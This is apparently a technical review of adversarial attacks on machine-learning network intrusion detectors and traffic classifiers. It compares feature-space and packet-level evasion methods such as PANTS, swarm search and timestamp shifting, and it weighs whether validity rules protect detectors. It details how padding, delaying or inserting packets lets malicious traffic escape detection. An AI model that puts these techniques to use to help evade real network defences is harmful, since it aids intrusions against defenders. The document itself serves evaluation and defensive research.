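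Jin and Apostolaki (2024) point out in *Robustifying ML-powered Network Classifiers with PANTS* that the attacker must also be able to produce the traffic. Suppose a flow has 10 packets over 2 seconds, and the attacker can add packets but not remove any. A perturbed record with a duration of 4 seconds and a rate of 2 packets per second describes 8 packets. Such traffic could exist, but this attacker can't produce it from that flow without removing two packets.

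### From a record back to packets

*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) describes the difficulty for any kind of object, including software, documents and network traffic. A feature mapping $\varphi$ turns an object $z$, here a sequence of packets, into the numbers $x = \varphi(z)$. An ordinary attack finds a perturbation $\delta$ for which the detector mislabels $x+\delta$. The attacker must then find a packet sequence $z'$ with $\varphi(z') = x+\delta$, which is called the inverse feature-mapping problem.

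Even when a record matches some packet sequences, most of those sequences won't carry out the attack. If it matches none, the attacker can at best find traffic whose record is similar.

Gradients don't help the attacker much either. They don't reliably show how the loss changes with each packet's size and timing, because some columns don't respond smoothly to those changes. Suppose a detector counts packets in two-second windows, and one packet arrives after 1.95 seconds. Delaying it by 0.04 seconds leaves the count unchanged, but delaying it by 0.06 seconds moves it into the next window and changes both counts by one. The slope is zero on either side of the boundary and undefined at the boundary, so it doesn't show that a slightly longer delay would matter. Mean packet size does respond smoothly to padding, but a typical record contains both kinds of column.

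### Four conditions for a real attack

Pierazzi and colleagues list four conditions that researchers should specify before claiming an attack on real objects. Their experiments were on Android malware, so the examples below apply the conditions to network traffic.

| Condition | What the researcher specifies | Example for an attack flow |
|---|---|---|
| Available transformations | The changes the attacker can make | Delay or pad the attacker's own packets, but not the server's replies |
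| Preserved semantics | What must stay the same, and the tests for it | A scan still finds the same open devices |
| Plausibility | What would look normal to a person | An analyst sees no strange run of identical packets |
| Robustness to preprocessing | The filters that the change must survive | A firewall doesn't remove the added packets before the detector |

Pierazzi and colleagues define preserved semantics through tests because no general procedure can decide whether two programs do the same thing. A claim that semantics are preserved is therefore only as reliable as the tests. In Jin and Apostolaki's example from internet telephony, delaying a call's packets might make a classifier label the call as web browsing, but it would also make the call unusable.

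Preprocessing matters when an attack relies on packets that the detector counts but the receiver drops. If a firewall in front of the detector discards those packets first, the record is the same as it would be without them, and the evasion may fail. If a study doesn't specify where the detector sits, readers can't tell whether the packets would reach it.

### Side-effect features

Altering a packet to change one column usually changes others too. The flow from the start of this report has packets of 60, 60, 40, 500 and 1,340 bytes over 0.2 seconds. In a feature-space attack, the attacker wants to raise the mean packet size from 400 to 420 bytes and change nothing else. To get that mean, the attacker pads one packet by 100 bytes.

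| Column | Original | Feature-space target | Pad the smallest packet | Pad the largest packet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean size | 400 | 420 | 420 | 420 |
| Total bytes | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,100 | 2,100 |
| Bytes per second | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,500 | 10,500 |
| Smallest packet | 40 | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| Largest packet | 1,340 | 1,340 | 1,340 | 1,440 |
| Standard deviation of size | 501 | 501 | 488 | 539 |

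Pierazzi and colleagues call the unintended changes side-effect features and write them as $\eta$, so that the altered traffic has the record

$$\varphi(z') = x + \delta + \eta .$$

A researcher who recomputes the dependent columns from the new mean would get the total and the rate right. But the last three rows depend on which packet the attacker padded, and the record doesn't contain that information.

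Side effects don't follow the gradient, so they can make the traffic look more or less malicious. If a detector treats a high standard deviation as suspicious, padding the smallest packet helps the attacker, while padding the largest makes detection more likely. Pierazzi and colleagues compare this to projection, because the attacker aims for one point and lands on another that real objects can reach. If the attacker aimed for the most benign-looking point that the feature-space rules allow, the real object can't look more benign than that and will often look less so.

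They also prove that an attack on real objects can exist only if a feature-space attack succeeds under the same limits. If one does, and the attacker can also produce every permitted feature change exactly, then an attack on real objects must exist. Images come close to meeting that second requirement, since an attacker can set each pixel separately, but flow records don't.

The first result gives feature-space tests a legitimate use. If no permitted change to a record fools the detector, no real traffic that obeys the same limits will fool it. But a search that finds no such change doesn't prove that none exists, because the search may be poor. In experiments by Simonetto and colleagues, PGD found no valid botnet examples, while their genetic search succeeded every time.

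### Searching with a target record

Traffic-space studies generally change the traffic in a permitted way, recompute the features, keep the change if it helps, and repeat. Pierazzi and colleagues distinguish two kinds of search: one that starts from random changes and learns which ones work, and one that uses a gradient to choose a direction.

Han, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detectors*, split the problem into two steps. First, a generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks trained against each other, produces a target record that looks benign but lies close to the malicious one. The target doesn't have to match any real traffic. Particle swarm optimisation then searches for traffic whose record is as close as possible to the target. In this method, each candidate in a group moves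 towards the best version it has found so far and the best version found by the whole group.

The search may change the gaps between the malicious packets and insert extra packets that the victim should ignore. It never deletes or reorders the original packets. With the larger of two budgets, it can add one packet for every two originals and make the traffic last up to five times as long.

Han and colleagues tested this on six kinds of attack traffic against Kitsune, a detector made of several autoencoders. Their attacker never queries the detector, and either knows which features Kitsune computes or has to guess them. The table shows the share of previously detected malicious packets that escaped detection.

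| Attack traffic | Attacker knows the features | Attacker guesses the features |
|---|---|---|
| Botnet | 99% | 83% |
| Fuzzing | 99% | 83% |
| Port scan | 98% | 36% |
| SSDP denial of service | 79% | 53% |
| Password guessing | 72% | 50% |
| Distributed denial of service (DDoS) | 56% | 33% |

Han and colleagues conclude that an attacker who has to guess the features is still strong. They say that the average reduction in the detector's malice score shrinks by no more than 20% when the attacker lacks this knowledge, but for the port scan it shrinks by more than that, from 55% to 26%.

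A large fall in the score may not be enough to avoid an alarm, as the DDoS row shows. The changes cut that traffic's score by 99.99% on average, but 44% of the packets still raised an alarm because their scores started many orders of magnitude higher than those of the other attacks.

#### Checking the altered traffic

Besides limiting changes to a permitted list, Han and colleagues replayed the original and altered traffic in test networks built from virtual machines and containers, then compared the results. In the botnet recording, for example, the attacker's scan had found eight open devices, so the altered scan had to find eight as well. They report that the final effect was the same for all six attacks, although the denial-of-service attacks delivered less traffic per second. This somewhat overstates the result, because the effect of a denial-of-service attack depends largely on its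 traffic rate.

Han and colleagues also require that the inserted packets provoke no response from the victim, but some have TCP sequence numbers outside the expected range, and a receiver answers such packets with an acknowledgement. Those replies would add packets that the search hadn't counted, so a detector that monitors both directions might compute a different record. Their evasion rates don't show whether these replies matter, because they describe the attack as offline.

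### Asking a solver for packets

Jin and Apostolaki's system, PANTS, uses a constraint solver instead of a swarm. The solver takes a list of equations, inequalities and logical conditions and either finds values that satisfy all of them or reports that none exist. PANTS works as follows:

1. Run an ordinary attack such as PGD on the record to get a target.
2. Rank the columns by how far the attack moved them.
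3. Ask the solver for packets that match the top column and obey every limit on the attacker.
4. Add the next column to the list. If the solver finds no answer, drop that column and try the one after it.
5. Recompute the features of each packet sequence that the solver finds, and check the classifier's label.

Their paper illustrates the conditions with a flow of three packets. The numbers used here are invented and don't come from the paper. The attacker sends packets 1 and 3, and the other side sends packet 2. The packets are 100, 900 and 200 bytes long and come after gaps of 10, 20 and 30 milliseconds. The attacker may delay or pad their own packets, but no packet can exceed 1,500 bytes and the total delay can't exceed 12 milliseconds, which is 20% of the original 60.

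Suppose the target has a mean size of 500 bytes, a mean gap of 22 milliseconds and a longest gap of 40 milliseconds, in that order of importance. The mean size requires 300 bytes of padding, which is possible. The mean gap requires the three gaps to add up to 66 milliseconds, so the attacker adds 6 milliseconds of delay, which is also possible. The longest gap would require packet 3 to wait 10 milliseconds longer, but the gaps would then add up to at least 70 milliseconds, exceeding the 66 allowed by the mean gap. The solver finds a contradiction, and PANTS drops the longest gap from the list. The packets it returns match two of the three columns, which may or may not fool the classifier.

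Step 5 is necessary because PANTS may drop parts of the target that made the record adversarial, though it always keeps the limits on the attacker.

#### Results on traffic classifiers

Jin and Apostolaki tested classifiers for network management rather than intrusion detectors. One recognised encrypted tunnels (VPNs), another identified mobile apps, and a third estimated the quality of video calls. They considered an attacker at one end of the connection, who could delay, pad and add packets, and an attacker along the route, who could only delay them.

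The median success rate was 35.31%, compared with 19.57% for Amoeba, which learns by trial and error how to alter each packet, and 10.31% for BAP, which trains a network to generate the changes. Success rates varied widely. Against the app classifiers, the attacker at one end of the connection succeeded 81% of the time when the model was a simple neural network that used computed statistics. The rate was 94% for a convolutional network and nearly 100% for a transformer, which both read packet sizes, directions and timing directly.

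The paper defines success in two ways, which makes these rates harder to interpret. One definition compares the new label with the classifier's original label, and the other compares it with the correct label. Under the second, a flow that the classifier had already mislabelled could count as a success. The unaltered classifiers were between 77% and 94% accurate, so such flows could affect the rates.

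The packets obey the stated limits by construction, but Jin and Apostolaki didn't send any of them over a live network. They also use a 20% limit on extra delay as a proxy for preserved semantics. This is sensible for many applications, but no one tested whether a video call still worked with the altered timing.

*Generating traffic level adversarial examples* (2025) describes traffic with Markov chains, which record how likely each kind of packet is to follow another. The method perturbs that description and rebuilds valid packet sequences from it, instead of trying to reconstruct packets from an ordinary flow record.

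### Two studies from 2026

Debicha, Kenaza and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Adversarial Traffic Generation*, studied detectors for the Internet of Things (IoT), networked devices such as cameras and sensors. Their method, Distance to Target Center (D2TC), moves a malicious flow towards the average benign flow. It changes up to three columns: duration, packets sent and bytes sent. It tries every combination of the three and takes larger steps until a surrogate detector labels the flow benign or it has taken ten steps.

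The attacker and the defender trained their own models on separate halves of the data. The defender's four models all scored above 90% on unaltered traffic, but on altered traffic they detected between 49% and 64% on average. XGBoost's detection of DDoS flows fell from 100% to 14% in the BoT-IoT dataset and from 96% to 38% in ToN-IoT. The average change in duration was often below one second.

The D2TC algorithm changes flow records, although Debicha and colleagues describe it as a way to manipulate raw traffic and explain how an attacker could delay, pad or add packets. They report no experiment that turned the altered records back into packets, so their results don't yet count on the strict view.

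One of the combinations changes the packet count but not the byte count. If a 600-byte flow went from 10 packets to 20, each packet would average 30 bytes, less than the 40 bytes that the IP and TCP headers take up. Debicha and colleagues say that their projection step keeps packets and bytes consistent, but they give no formula for it. D2TC can also lower a count when benign flows have fewer packets, and the attacker would then have to leave out part of the attack.

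#### Timing changes on industrial networks

Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Kabachi (2026), in *Out of Sync, Out of Sight*, started from packets instead, altering only the timestamps in recordings from industrial test networks. Their detectors summarise each two-second window of a flow with five features: packet count, total bytes, duration, and the mean and standard deviation of the gaps between packets. The method moves packets near a window boundary into the neighbouring window, then recomputes all five features. No packet moves by more than one second or by more than the flow's usual variation in timing.

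The attacker does not need to query the detector or have a model of benign traffic. The table shows some of the results at the largest time limit, measured as the share of previously detected windows that escaped detection.

| Dataset and attack | Random forest | Neural network | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToN-IoT, DDoS | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ToN-IoT, backdoor | 22% | 23% | 17% |
| ToN-IoT, ransomware | 6% | 41% | 6% |
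| DataSense, malware | 10% | 28% | 10% |
| DataSense, DDoS | 87% | 96% | 85% |

The DDoS traffic in DataSense is the slow kind that holds connections open, so a window may contain only a few packets. Moving them can empty the window, leaving the detector nothing to classify. Ennaji and colleagues acknowledge that part of the success comes from emptied windows. But the moved packets are still in the next window, where they may raise an alarm. To know whether the whole attack escaped, a defender would need a result for each flow rather than each window.

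Larger shifts were also easier to detect. A clock-drift monitor missed 92% of the altered backdoor traffic at the smallest time limit but only 34% at the largest.

Ennaji and colleagues then checked whether the altered windows were arithmetically consistent. For the backdoor traffic, between 2.6% and 15.1% failed the check, compared with roughly 44% to 67% for attacks that changed the features directly. On some DataSense traffic, the timing attack did no better than those attacks. This is strange, because features computed from the same set of packets can't contradict each other. Ennaji and colleagues attribute this to windows with very few packets, which would mean the check is rejecting records that real packets produced.

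Another possible cause is packet order. Ennaji and colleagues say that the order within a flow doesn't change, but their published algorithm adds a separate random shift to each packet and never checks the order. Two packets close to a boundary could swap places. If the program then computed gaps without sorting the packets again, some would be negative.

Editing timestamps also differs from sending packets at different times. If an attacker delays a TCP packet, the receiver's acknowledgement comes later, and a long delay may cause a retransmission. A recording with edited timestamps contains none of these reactions. Recomputing the features guarantees that they match the edited recording, but a real connection might have produced a different one.

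### Objections to traffic-space tests

Critics object to the cost. Changing a number in a record takes almost no time, whereas PANTS produced about 1.7 examples per second on average and about 0.3 in its slowest setting. Even that speed required shortcuts. If an attacker may insert up to $j$ packets anywhere in a flow of $k$ packets, the solver has to run

$$\sum_{m=0}^{j} \binom{m+k}{m}$$

times to cover every arrangement. For 20 extra packets in a flow of 10, that is about 85 million runs. Jin and Apostolaki therefore split each flow into chunks and insert packets only at the end of a chunk, so the search never considers most of the possible arrangements.

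The results also depend heavily on the program that computes the features. Han and colleagues tested the same botnet traffic against the same types of model using two such programs. AfterImage, which Kitsune uses, updates its statistics with every packet, while CICFlowMeter summarises whole connections.

| Model | Evasion with AfterImage | Evasion with CICFlowMeter |
|---|---|---|
| Kitsune's autoencoders | 99% | 39% |
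| Support vector machine | 40% | 85% |
| Isolation forest | 34% | 37% |

With AfterImage, the autoencoders look far weaker than the support vector machine, a model that separates the classes with a boundary as far as possible from both. The ranking reverses with CICFlowMeter. A model's result with one set of features is therefore a poor guide to its result with another. Supporters can reply that this is a reason to test the complete system, since a defender has to run a particular program anyway.

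The most serious objection is that a failed attack doesn't show that a detector is safe. Han and colleagues compared their method with an older attack that made similar changes to the traffic and used full knowledge of the detector. The older attack got 0.5% of the botnet packets past an isolation forest, a detector that flags points that are easy to separate from the rest. Their own attack used less knowledge and got 34% past it. Anyone who ran only the older attack would have concluded that the detector was almost immune.

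A solver's answer that no packets exist means only that no permitted traffic matches that particular set of column values. A different set might fool the classifier just as well. The answer also covers only the changes that the researcher thought to allow. If an attacker can split a packet in two but the list of permitted changes doesn't include this, the test will miss every attack that uses splitting.

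A mathematical certificate can rule out successful attacks within a stated limit on changes. *CertTA* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) offers such certificates for traffic classifiers that use different models and flow representations. The limit still has to describe what an attacker can do. Jin and Apostolaki point out that an earlier method, BARS, certifies changes to features, and that inserting a single packet can easily move a record outside the certified region.

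These objections don't make feature-space tests better evidence of safety, because those tests can fail in the same ways. A researcher can conclude more from a successful traffic-space attack than from a successful feature-space attack, since at least one sequence of packets produces the record. The objections mostly limit what a researcher can conclude when a traffic-space attack fails.

### Why the gap is narrower on the CAN bus

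If a CAN detector reads raw data bytes, its features are easy to turn back into traffic. When a masked and rounded perturbation gives the bytes 97, 255, 0 and 40, the attacker puts those four values in a frame and doesn't need a solver. Within the data field, the detector's input comes close to meeting the second condition that Pierazzi and colleagues proved, which is that for every permitted change to the numbers, some frame produces exactly that change. The identifier and DLC must stay fixed and the padding must stay at zero, which a mask ensures.

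The difference grows further when a detector uses timing or several frames at once. Liu and colleagues' detector, for example, also receives the time since the previous frame. Suppose two genuine frames are 10 milliseconds apart and an attacker inserts a frame 4 milliseconds after the first. The inserted frame has an interval of 4 milliseconds, and the next genuine frame's interval falls from 10 milliseconds to 6. The shortened interval is a side-effect feature of a frame that the attacker never altered. In a detector that reads windows of 40 frames, the inserted frame also pushes a genuine one out of the window.

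The attacker can't choose the gap exactly either, because a frame has to wait for a free bus and for any waiting frame with a lower identifier. At 500,000 bits per second, a frame with eight data bytes takes at least 0.216 milliseconds to send, so a few waiting frames can delay an inserted one by most of a millisecond. A researcher who adds a forged frame to a log can give it any timestamp, even one when another frame was still being sent.

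A researcher can simulate these waiting times if the log is complete and the bus speed is known. The ECUs' reactions are much harder to simulate. If a forged wheel speed makes the brake controller respond, the controller's later frames will differ from those in the log, and so will the detector's input. Some cars also cut off a sender that transmits too quickly, as Lampe and Meng found with the Silverado. Testing either effect requires real ECUs on a live bus, for instance on an isolated lab bench or in a car on rollers.

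## Do validity rules protect detectors?

Validity rules limit the changes an attacker can make, so a detector may be safer than it appears in a test without them. The three views first disagree about how much safer. A test that uses only masks and ranges greatly exaggerates the danger if relations between fields stop most attacks, but it is accurate enough if attackers can easily find other changes that obey those relations.

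Studies of the NSL-KDD dataset seem to reach opposite conclusions about whether validity rules protect detectors. Sheatsley, McDaniel and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains*, fooled detectors more than 95% of the time with flow records that obeyed the study's validity rules. Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2021), in *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, found that enforcing rules restored up to 34% of a classifier's accuracy. Grini, Taheri and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks*, reported that removing invalid examples reduced the severity of most attacks by 52.49% to 99.84%.

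### Attacks that obey the rules from the start

The rules in the 2020 study all depend on one column, the protocol. Sheatsley and colleagues recorded which other columns ever appear with each protocol in the training data, and allowed only those combinations. NSL-KDD has 123 columns once each category has its own yes-or-no column. A TCP flow may use 112 of them, a UDP flow 27, and an ICMP flow 29. ICMP is the protocol used by network tests such as ping.

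The attack adapts an older one, the Jacobian-based saliency map approach (JSMA). For each column, JSMA estimates how much a small change would raise the score of the label the attacker wants and lower the scores of the others. It changes the most promising column and repeats the calculation. The original version moves every column in the same direction, up or down, which the researcher sets in advance, while the adapted version picks the better direction for each column.

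The attack also checks the rules after every change. For example, if it starts with a UDP flow that uses the file-transfer service TFTP, the most promising change may be to switch the service to FTP. In the training data, FTP occurs only with TCP, so the attack also switches the protocol to TCP, sets to zero every column that never occurs with TCP, and from then on considers only columns that occur with TCP.

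#### Results on weak detectors

The detectors were neural networks with an average accuracy of 77% on NSL-KDD and 75% on UNSW-NB15. One of the NSL-KDD networks labelled 2,532 of 6,416 attack flows (39%) benign before anyone altered them. The adversarial attack was applied to the remaining 3,884. It succeeded at least 99% of the time for every type of attack flow and changed about four columns on average. The success rate of over 95% therefore describes only flows that a mediocre detector had caught.

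Many of the changes exploited quirks of the NSL-KDD dataset. The attack often set the service to IRC, a chat protocol, because most IRC flows in the dataset are benign. A detector trained on other traffic might not have this weakness.

Sheatsley and colleagues also counted which changes the adapted attack made most often, then applied the most common ones to every flow. These "adversarial sketches" are universal perturbations, like the one Zhang and colleagues tested. A sketch of about five columns fooled some of the networks 100% of the time, and three columns were sometimes enough to fool a network on more than 80% of the flows. Sketches worked on average 97% of the time against other networks of the same kind, compared with 73% for changes computed separately for each flow.

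However, they don't describe checking each flow after applying a sketch. A sketch that sets the service to IRC but leaves the protocol unchanged would turn a UDP flow into one that breaks their rules.

In a further test, they froze random sets of NSL-KDD's 41 original columns and made about 17.7 million adversarial examples. The success rate began to fall when the attacker could change only about 12 columns. With five, it was still just under 50%, even though the test used flows that the detector classified with high confidence. In the journal version of this work, *Adversarial examples for network intrusion detection systems* (2022), Sheatsley, Papernot and colleagues also conclude that network constraints don't appear to add robustness.

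That conclusion is broader than the rules Sheatsley and colleagues tested can support. The rules limit which columns a flow may use but hardly restrict how the values in those columns relate to each other. For example, NSL-KDD has one column for the share of recent connections to the same service and another for the share to different services. Sheatsley and colleagues point out that such columns are inverses of each other, but their rules still let an attack raise both.

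### Rules learned from data

The 2021 study replaced the protocol rules with rules that a program learned from recorded examples. The program uses an algorithm by the computer scientist Leslie Valiant, which starts with every possible rule of a certain form and deletes any that a genuine example breaks.

Sheatsley and colleagues illustrate this with two yes-or-no features, here called A and B. The data contains one example where both are false and one where both are true.

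| Possible rule | Both false | Both true | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B is true | Breaks the rule | Obeys it | Deleted |
| A is true or B is false | Obeys it | Obeys it | Kept |
| A is false or B is true | Obeys it | Obeys it | Kept |
| A or B is false | Obeys it | Breaks the rule | Deleted |

Together, the two remaining rules require A and B to be equal. The algorithm learned this without seeing any invalid examples. But if A and B can differ in real traffic and the recording doesn't include such a case, the algorithm will wrongly forbid it.

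For columns with more than two values, a rule lists some values for each column, and a flow obeys the rule if at least one of its columns has a listed value. Numeric columns are first divided into ranges. The length of the lists determines how strict the rules are. In an example with 16 possible combinations, four of them in the data, the learned rules accept seven combinations if each list has one value and five if it has two. If each list has three values, the rules accept only the original four, which means the algorithm has memorised the data.

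Sheatsley and colleagues used one value per column in their experiments because they wanted the loosest rules and therefore the strongest attacker. This setting can miss obvious relations. The four flows in another of their examples are SSH (remote login) over TCP, DNS over TCP, DNS over UDP, and NTP (clock setting) over UDP. With lists of two services, the algorithm correctly forbids SSH over UDP and NTP over TCP. With lists of one, every possible rule conflicts with at least one of the four flows, so the algorithm learns nothing about which services go with which protocols.

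The number of possible rules grows exponentially with the number of columns, so Sheatsley and colleagues cut NSL-KDD from 41 columns to 11. This lowered the detector's accuracy from 77% to 70%. The cut also removed the protocol and service columns. The 2020 rules depended entirely on the protocol, so the two studies tested almost completely different rules, even though both used NSL-KDD.

The algorithm learned 5,330 rules for NSL-KDD and 1,995 for a dataset of phishing and legitimate websites. Some of the NSL-KDD rules make sense to a network engineer, such as the rule that a rejected connection can't have carried any data. When the algorithm learned only from the training portion, 1.7% of the genuine flows in the test portion broke its rules.

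#### Repair with a logic solver

Sheatsley and colleagues ran PGD for up to 35 steps of 0.01, keeping each column within the values seen for that class of traffic. They then passed each invalid example to a logic solver, which could change at most 20% of the columns, or two of the 11 in NSL-KDD. The solver selected the columns whose values satisfied the fewest rules.

When PGD ran for more than 10 steps, at least 60% and as many as 82% of its examples broke the rules on both datasets. Repairing these examples then undid much of the attack, because the solver looks for a valid record without checking whether it still evades the detector.

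The 34% gain in accuracy comes from phishing data, not network traffic, and it depends on how Sheatsley and colleagues scored failed repairs. The solver found no valid version of about 40% of PGD's phishing examples, and they counted all of these as correctly classified. That choice alone could add up to 40 percentage points to the accuracy. It is a fair way to score this attack, since an invalid example is a failed attempt, but it doesn't show that the detector would have recognised a better attempt.

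They also designed Constrained Saliency Projection (CSP), an attack whose examples are easier to repair. Like JSMA, it changes one column at a time. After 10 steps, at most 10% of its examples broke the rules, compared with nearly 60% for PGD, and the solver could repair almost all of them. In early experiments, they had tried enforcing the rules at every step instead. This sometimes trapped the attack in a small region around the original record, so enforcing the rules during the attack doesn't guarantee success.

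### Removing invalid examples

Grini and colleagues ran seven standard attacks (FGSM, BIM, PGD, C&W, DeepFool, JSMA and ZOO) on the malicious flows in NSL-KDD, then discarded the examples that failed a validity filter instead of repairing them. For the worst attack, 80.3% of the examples were invalid. C&W produced the fewest invalid examples. PGD, FGSM and BIM produced many, which Grini and colleagues attribute to these attacks changing every column.

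#### Problems with the filter

The printed filter converts the yes-or-no columns to whole numbers, then keeps a flow only if it has the TCP protocol, a TCP service and a TCP flag. It lists UDP and ICMP services but has no step that accepts UDP or ICMP flows. If the experiments applied the filter as printed to all the malicious flows, it would have discarded every UDP and ICMP flow, including unmodified ones.

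This would inflate the count of invalid examples, but Grini and colleagues don't give the share of non-TCP flows, so the size of the effect is unknown. It can't explain the large differences between attacks, because each attack would lose roughly the same UDP and ICMP flows.

The conversion to whole numbers could matter more. The text describes rounding to the nearest whole number, but the pseudocode uses "cast", which drops the fraction in most programming languages. Suppose FGSM lowers the TCP column from 1 to 0.9. Rounding restores the 1, but dropping the fraction gives 0, and the filter discards the flow. FGSM, BIM and PGD change every column they can, so this would affect them most. It might explain why one type of neural network yielded no valid examples under these three attacks and DeepFool.

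In other respects the filter is too lenient. It requires at least one TCP service but doesn't reject a flow with two, although the text says that exactly one category must apply. It also doesn't check relations between numeric columns. The true share of invalid examples could therefore be higher or lower than 80.3%.

#### What "severity" measures

Grini and colleagues don't define severity. It could be a share of all the examples or only of those that pass the filter.

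They also tried the examples on seven other detectors. These are four of the results.

| Detector and attack | Severity before filtering | Severity after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine, PGD | 53.80 | 1.70 |
| Random forest, DeepFool | 48.45 | 4.27 |
| Support vector machine, JSMA | 36.32 | 25.55 |
| Nearest neighbours, JSMA | 35.39 | 44.13 |

The last row suggests that severity is calculated as a share of the remaining examples, because removing examples can't raise a share of the original total. If so, the PGD and DeepFool examples that passed the filter were much less effective than the ones it removed.

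The flows that survive filtering may be ones the attacks barely changed. After filtering, DeepFool, PGD and BIM have identical severity on each of the four conventional detectors, for instance 1.70 on the support vector machine and 2.35 on the decision tree. Three different attacks would be unlikely to produce identical results unless nearly the same flows had survived with little effective change.

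The paper's conclusion partly contradicts these results. It states that constraints make models more robust, but also that limiting examples to valid ranges "often amplifies their impact". In the published comparison, severity rose in only one of 42 combinations of detector and attack.

### Ignoring the rules or adapting to them

The most natural explanation for the disagreement is that the studies measured different attackers. A filter shows how an attacker fares who ignored the rules and got lucky. An attack with the rules built in shows how one fares who planned for them. For the same flows, detector and budget, and with success counted as a share of the original flows,

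$$\text{filtered attack} \;\le\; \text{best attack within the rules} \;\le\; \text{best attack without rules}.$$

An attacker who adapts could use any example that survives the filter, so filtering can only underestimate the danger. Suppose an attack that ignores the validity rules fools a detector on 95 of 100 flows and only 20 of the results are valid, but a careful search finds valid examples that fool it on 80. The rules then stop at most 15 attacks, though filtering alone would give a figure of 75.

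Earlier experiments on botnet records fit this explanation. Chernikova and Oprea's FENCE and the genetic search by Simonetto and colleagues almost always succeeded while following the validity rules. Repairing or discarding PGD's invalid examples left no successful attacks.

The closest thing to a direct test is a repeat of the 2021 phishing experiment with a different attack. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) used the same dataset and rules from Valiant's algorithm. Its attack scales each step to the column's range and keeps whole numbers and categories valid throughout. The attack runs repeatedly, each time freezing the column that contributes least, so that the final example changes few columns. A solver then repairs any rules that are still broken, changing as few columns as it can.

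| Attack on the phishing data | Obeys the rules | Obeys the rules and fools the detector |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, as reported in 2021 | 60% | 60% |
| CSP, as reported in 2021 | 100% | 60% |
| PGD, rebuilt by Ben-Tov and colleagues from the 2021 description | 89.4% | 32.4% |
| PGD, tuned by Ben-Tov and colleagues | 100% | 67.1% |
| CaFA | 100% | 87.6% |

CaFA's success rate is well above the 60% from 2021, so much of the protection the rules seemed to provide came from a weak attack. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because Ben-Tov and colleagues trained a larger network, divided numeric columns into ranges differently and let the solver change up to half of the columns instead of a fifth. Their rebuilt version of the 2021 PGD attack also did much worse than the original, which shows how sensitive these results are to implementation details.

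The first two rows complicate the explanation, because an attack that plans for the rules must also be good at evasion. Ben-Tov and colleagues read the 2021 results as showing that every PGD example the solver could repair still fooled the detector, so the restored accuracy came mainly from examples it couldn't repair. CSP planned for the rules, so all its examples were valid, but it fooled the detector no more often than PGD.

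An attack that follows the rules may also have a low success rate because the detector is hard to fool even without them. The genetic search fooled Simonetto and colleagues' random forest on only 5.41% of the botnet records, but an older attack that ignored the rules fooled it on only 13.02%.

### Differences in rules, budgets and scoring

Adaptation can't be the whole explanation, because the three studies also differ in almost everything else. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024) sorts rules into four kinds: columns that can't change, limits on values, types such as whole numbers or categories, and relations between columns. The table uses the last three because none of the studies listed unchangeable columns in its main experiment.

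| | Sheatsley and colleagues (2020) | Sheatsley and colleagues (2021) | Grini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | NSL-KDD and UNSW-NB15 | NSL-KDD with 11 columns, and phishing websites | NSL-KDD |
| Limits on values | Legal values for each column | Values seen in the same class | None for numeric columns in the printed filter |
| Types | Categories switch as a whole | Categories switch as a whole | Yes-or-no columns become 0 or 1 |
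| Relations | The protocol limits which columns a flow may use | Thousands of learned rules | TCP requires a TCP service and flag |
| Size of the change | About 4 columns on average for one network | Up to 35 steps of 0.01 in numeric columns | Not stated |
| Success | The detector labels an attack benign | The detector gives any wrong label | "Severity", undefined |

The 2020 and 2025 studies have the most in common. Grini and colleagues took the idea of a primary feature from the 2020 study, used the same dataset and included the ordinary JSMA among their attacks. JSMA was also one of the two attacks that best survived their filter, which suggests that changing only a few columns helps an attack obey protocol rules even when it doesn't check them. The 2020 study didn't include a filtered version of the ordinary JSMA, so it can't show how much of its attack's success came from checking the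 rules and how much from changing few columns.

The difference in scoring also matters. The 2021 study counted it as a success when the detector labelled a benign flow as an attack, or one type of attack as another, though neither error would help an attacker go undetected. The 2020 study counted only the label "benign" as a success.

The best-known figures are also maxima and don't describe a typical attack. The highest shares of invalid examples that each team found were 82% and 80.3%, and the largest gain in accuracy was 34%. In the 2021 study alone, the share of invalid examples after 10 steps ranged from 10% or less for CSP to nearly 60% for PGD. It would be wrong to combine the figures and say that rules remove 82% of attacks and restore 34% of accuracy on network data.

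#### Stricter rules

To test how good learned rules are, Ben-Tov and colleagues took records of a bank's marketing campaign and broke, one at a time, four known rules that people had written down for the data. The roughly 51,000 rules from Valiant's algorithm accepted 99.1% of the genuine records but caught only 7.9% of the broken ones. An example that satisfies such rules may easily be impossible, so CaFA's 87.6% on the phishing data is not a rate of workable attacks either.

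Denial constraints, a different kind of rule stating that certain conditions can't all hold at once, did better. A set of 5,000 caught 75.1% of the broken records and accepted 88.3% of the genuine ones. A much larger set caught every broken record but accepted only 14.4% of the genuine ones, which makes it useless as a test of validity.

Stricter rules also made attacks harder. On the bank data, CaFA's success rate was about 78% with a loose set of denial constraints and about 30% with the stricter set of 5,000. This is the best evidence that rules can protect a model from an attacker who plans for them. However, the stricter set rejects almost 12% of genuine records, so it probably rejects some workable attacks too. A better attack than CaFA might also succeed more than 30% of the time.

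#### Rules added on purpose

If rules make attacks harder, a defender could try adding some. Simonetto and colleagues picked pairs of important columns and gave the detector an extra yes-or-no column for each pair. The new column is 1 if exactly one of the two values is above its average in the training data. The attacker knows this formula, and an altered record is valid only if its extra columns still match the others.

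On the botnet data, the genetic search's success rate against the neural network dropped from 100% to 0%. On a set of loan applications, it dropped only from 97.48% to 80.43%. Against the random forest on the botnet data, it rose slightly, from 5.41% to 6.63%.

The drop to 0% may be due more to the search than to the defence. An attacker who sends real packets can't break the new rule, because the defender's software computes the extra columns from whatever arrives. An attack on flow records could imitate this by recomputing the columns after each change, as FENCE does for related columns. The genetic search appears to look for each extra column's value by trial and error. A version that recomputed the extra columns would be a fairer test of the defence.

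### A test that would settle the question

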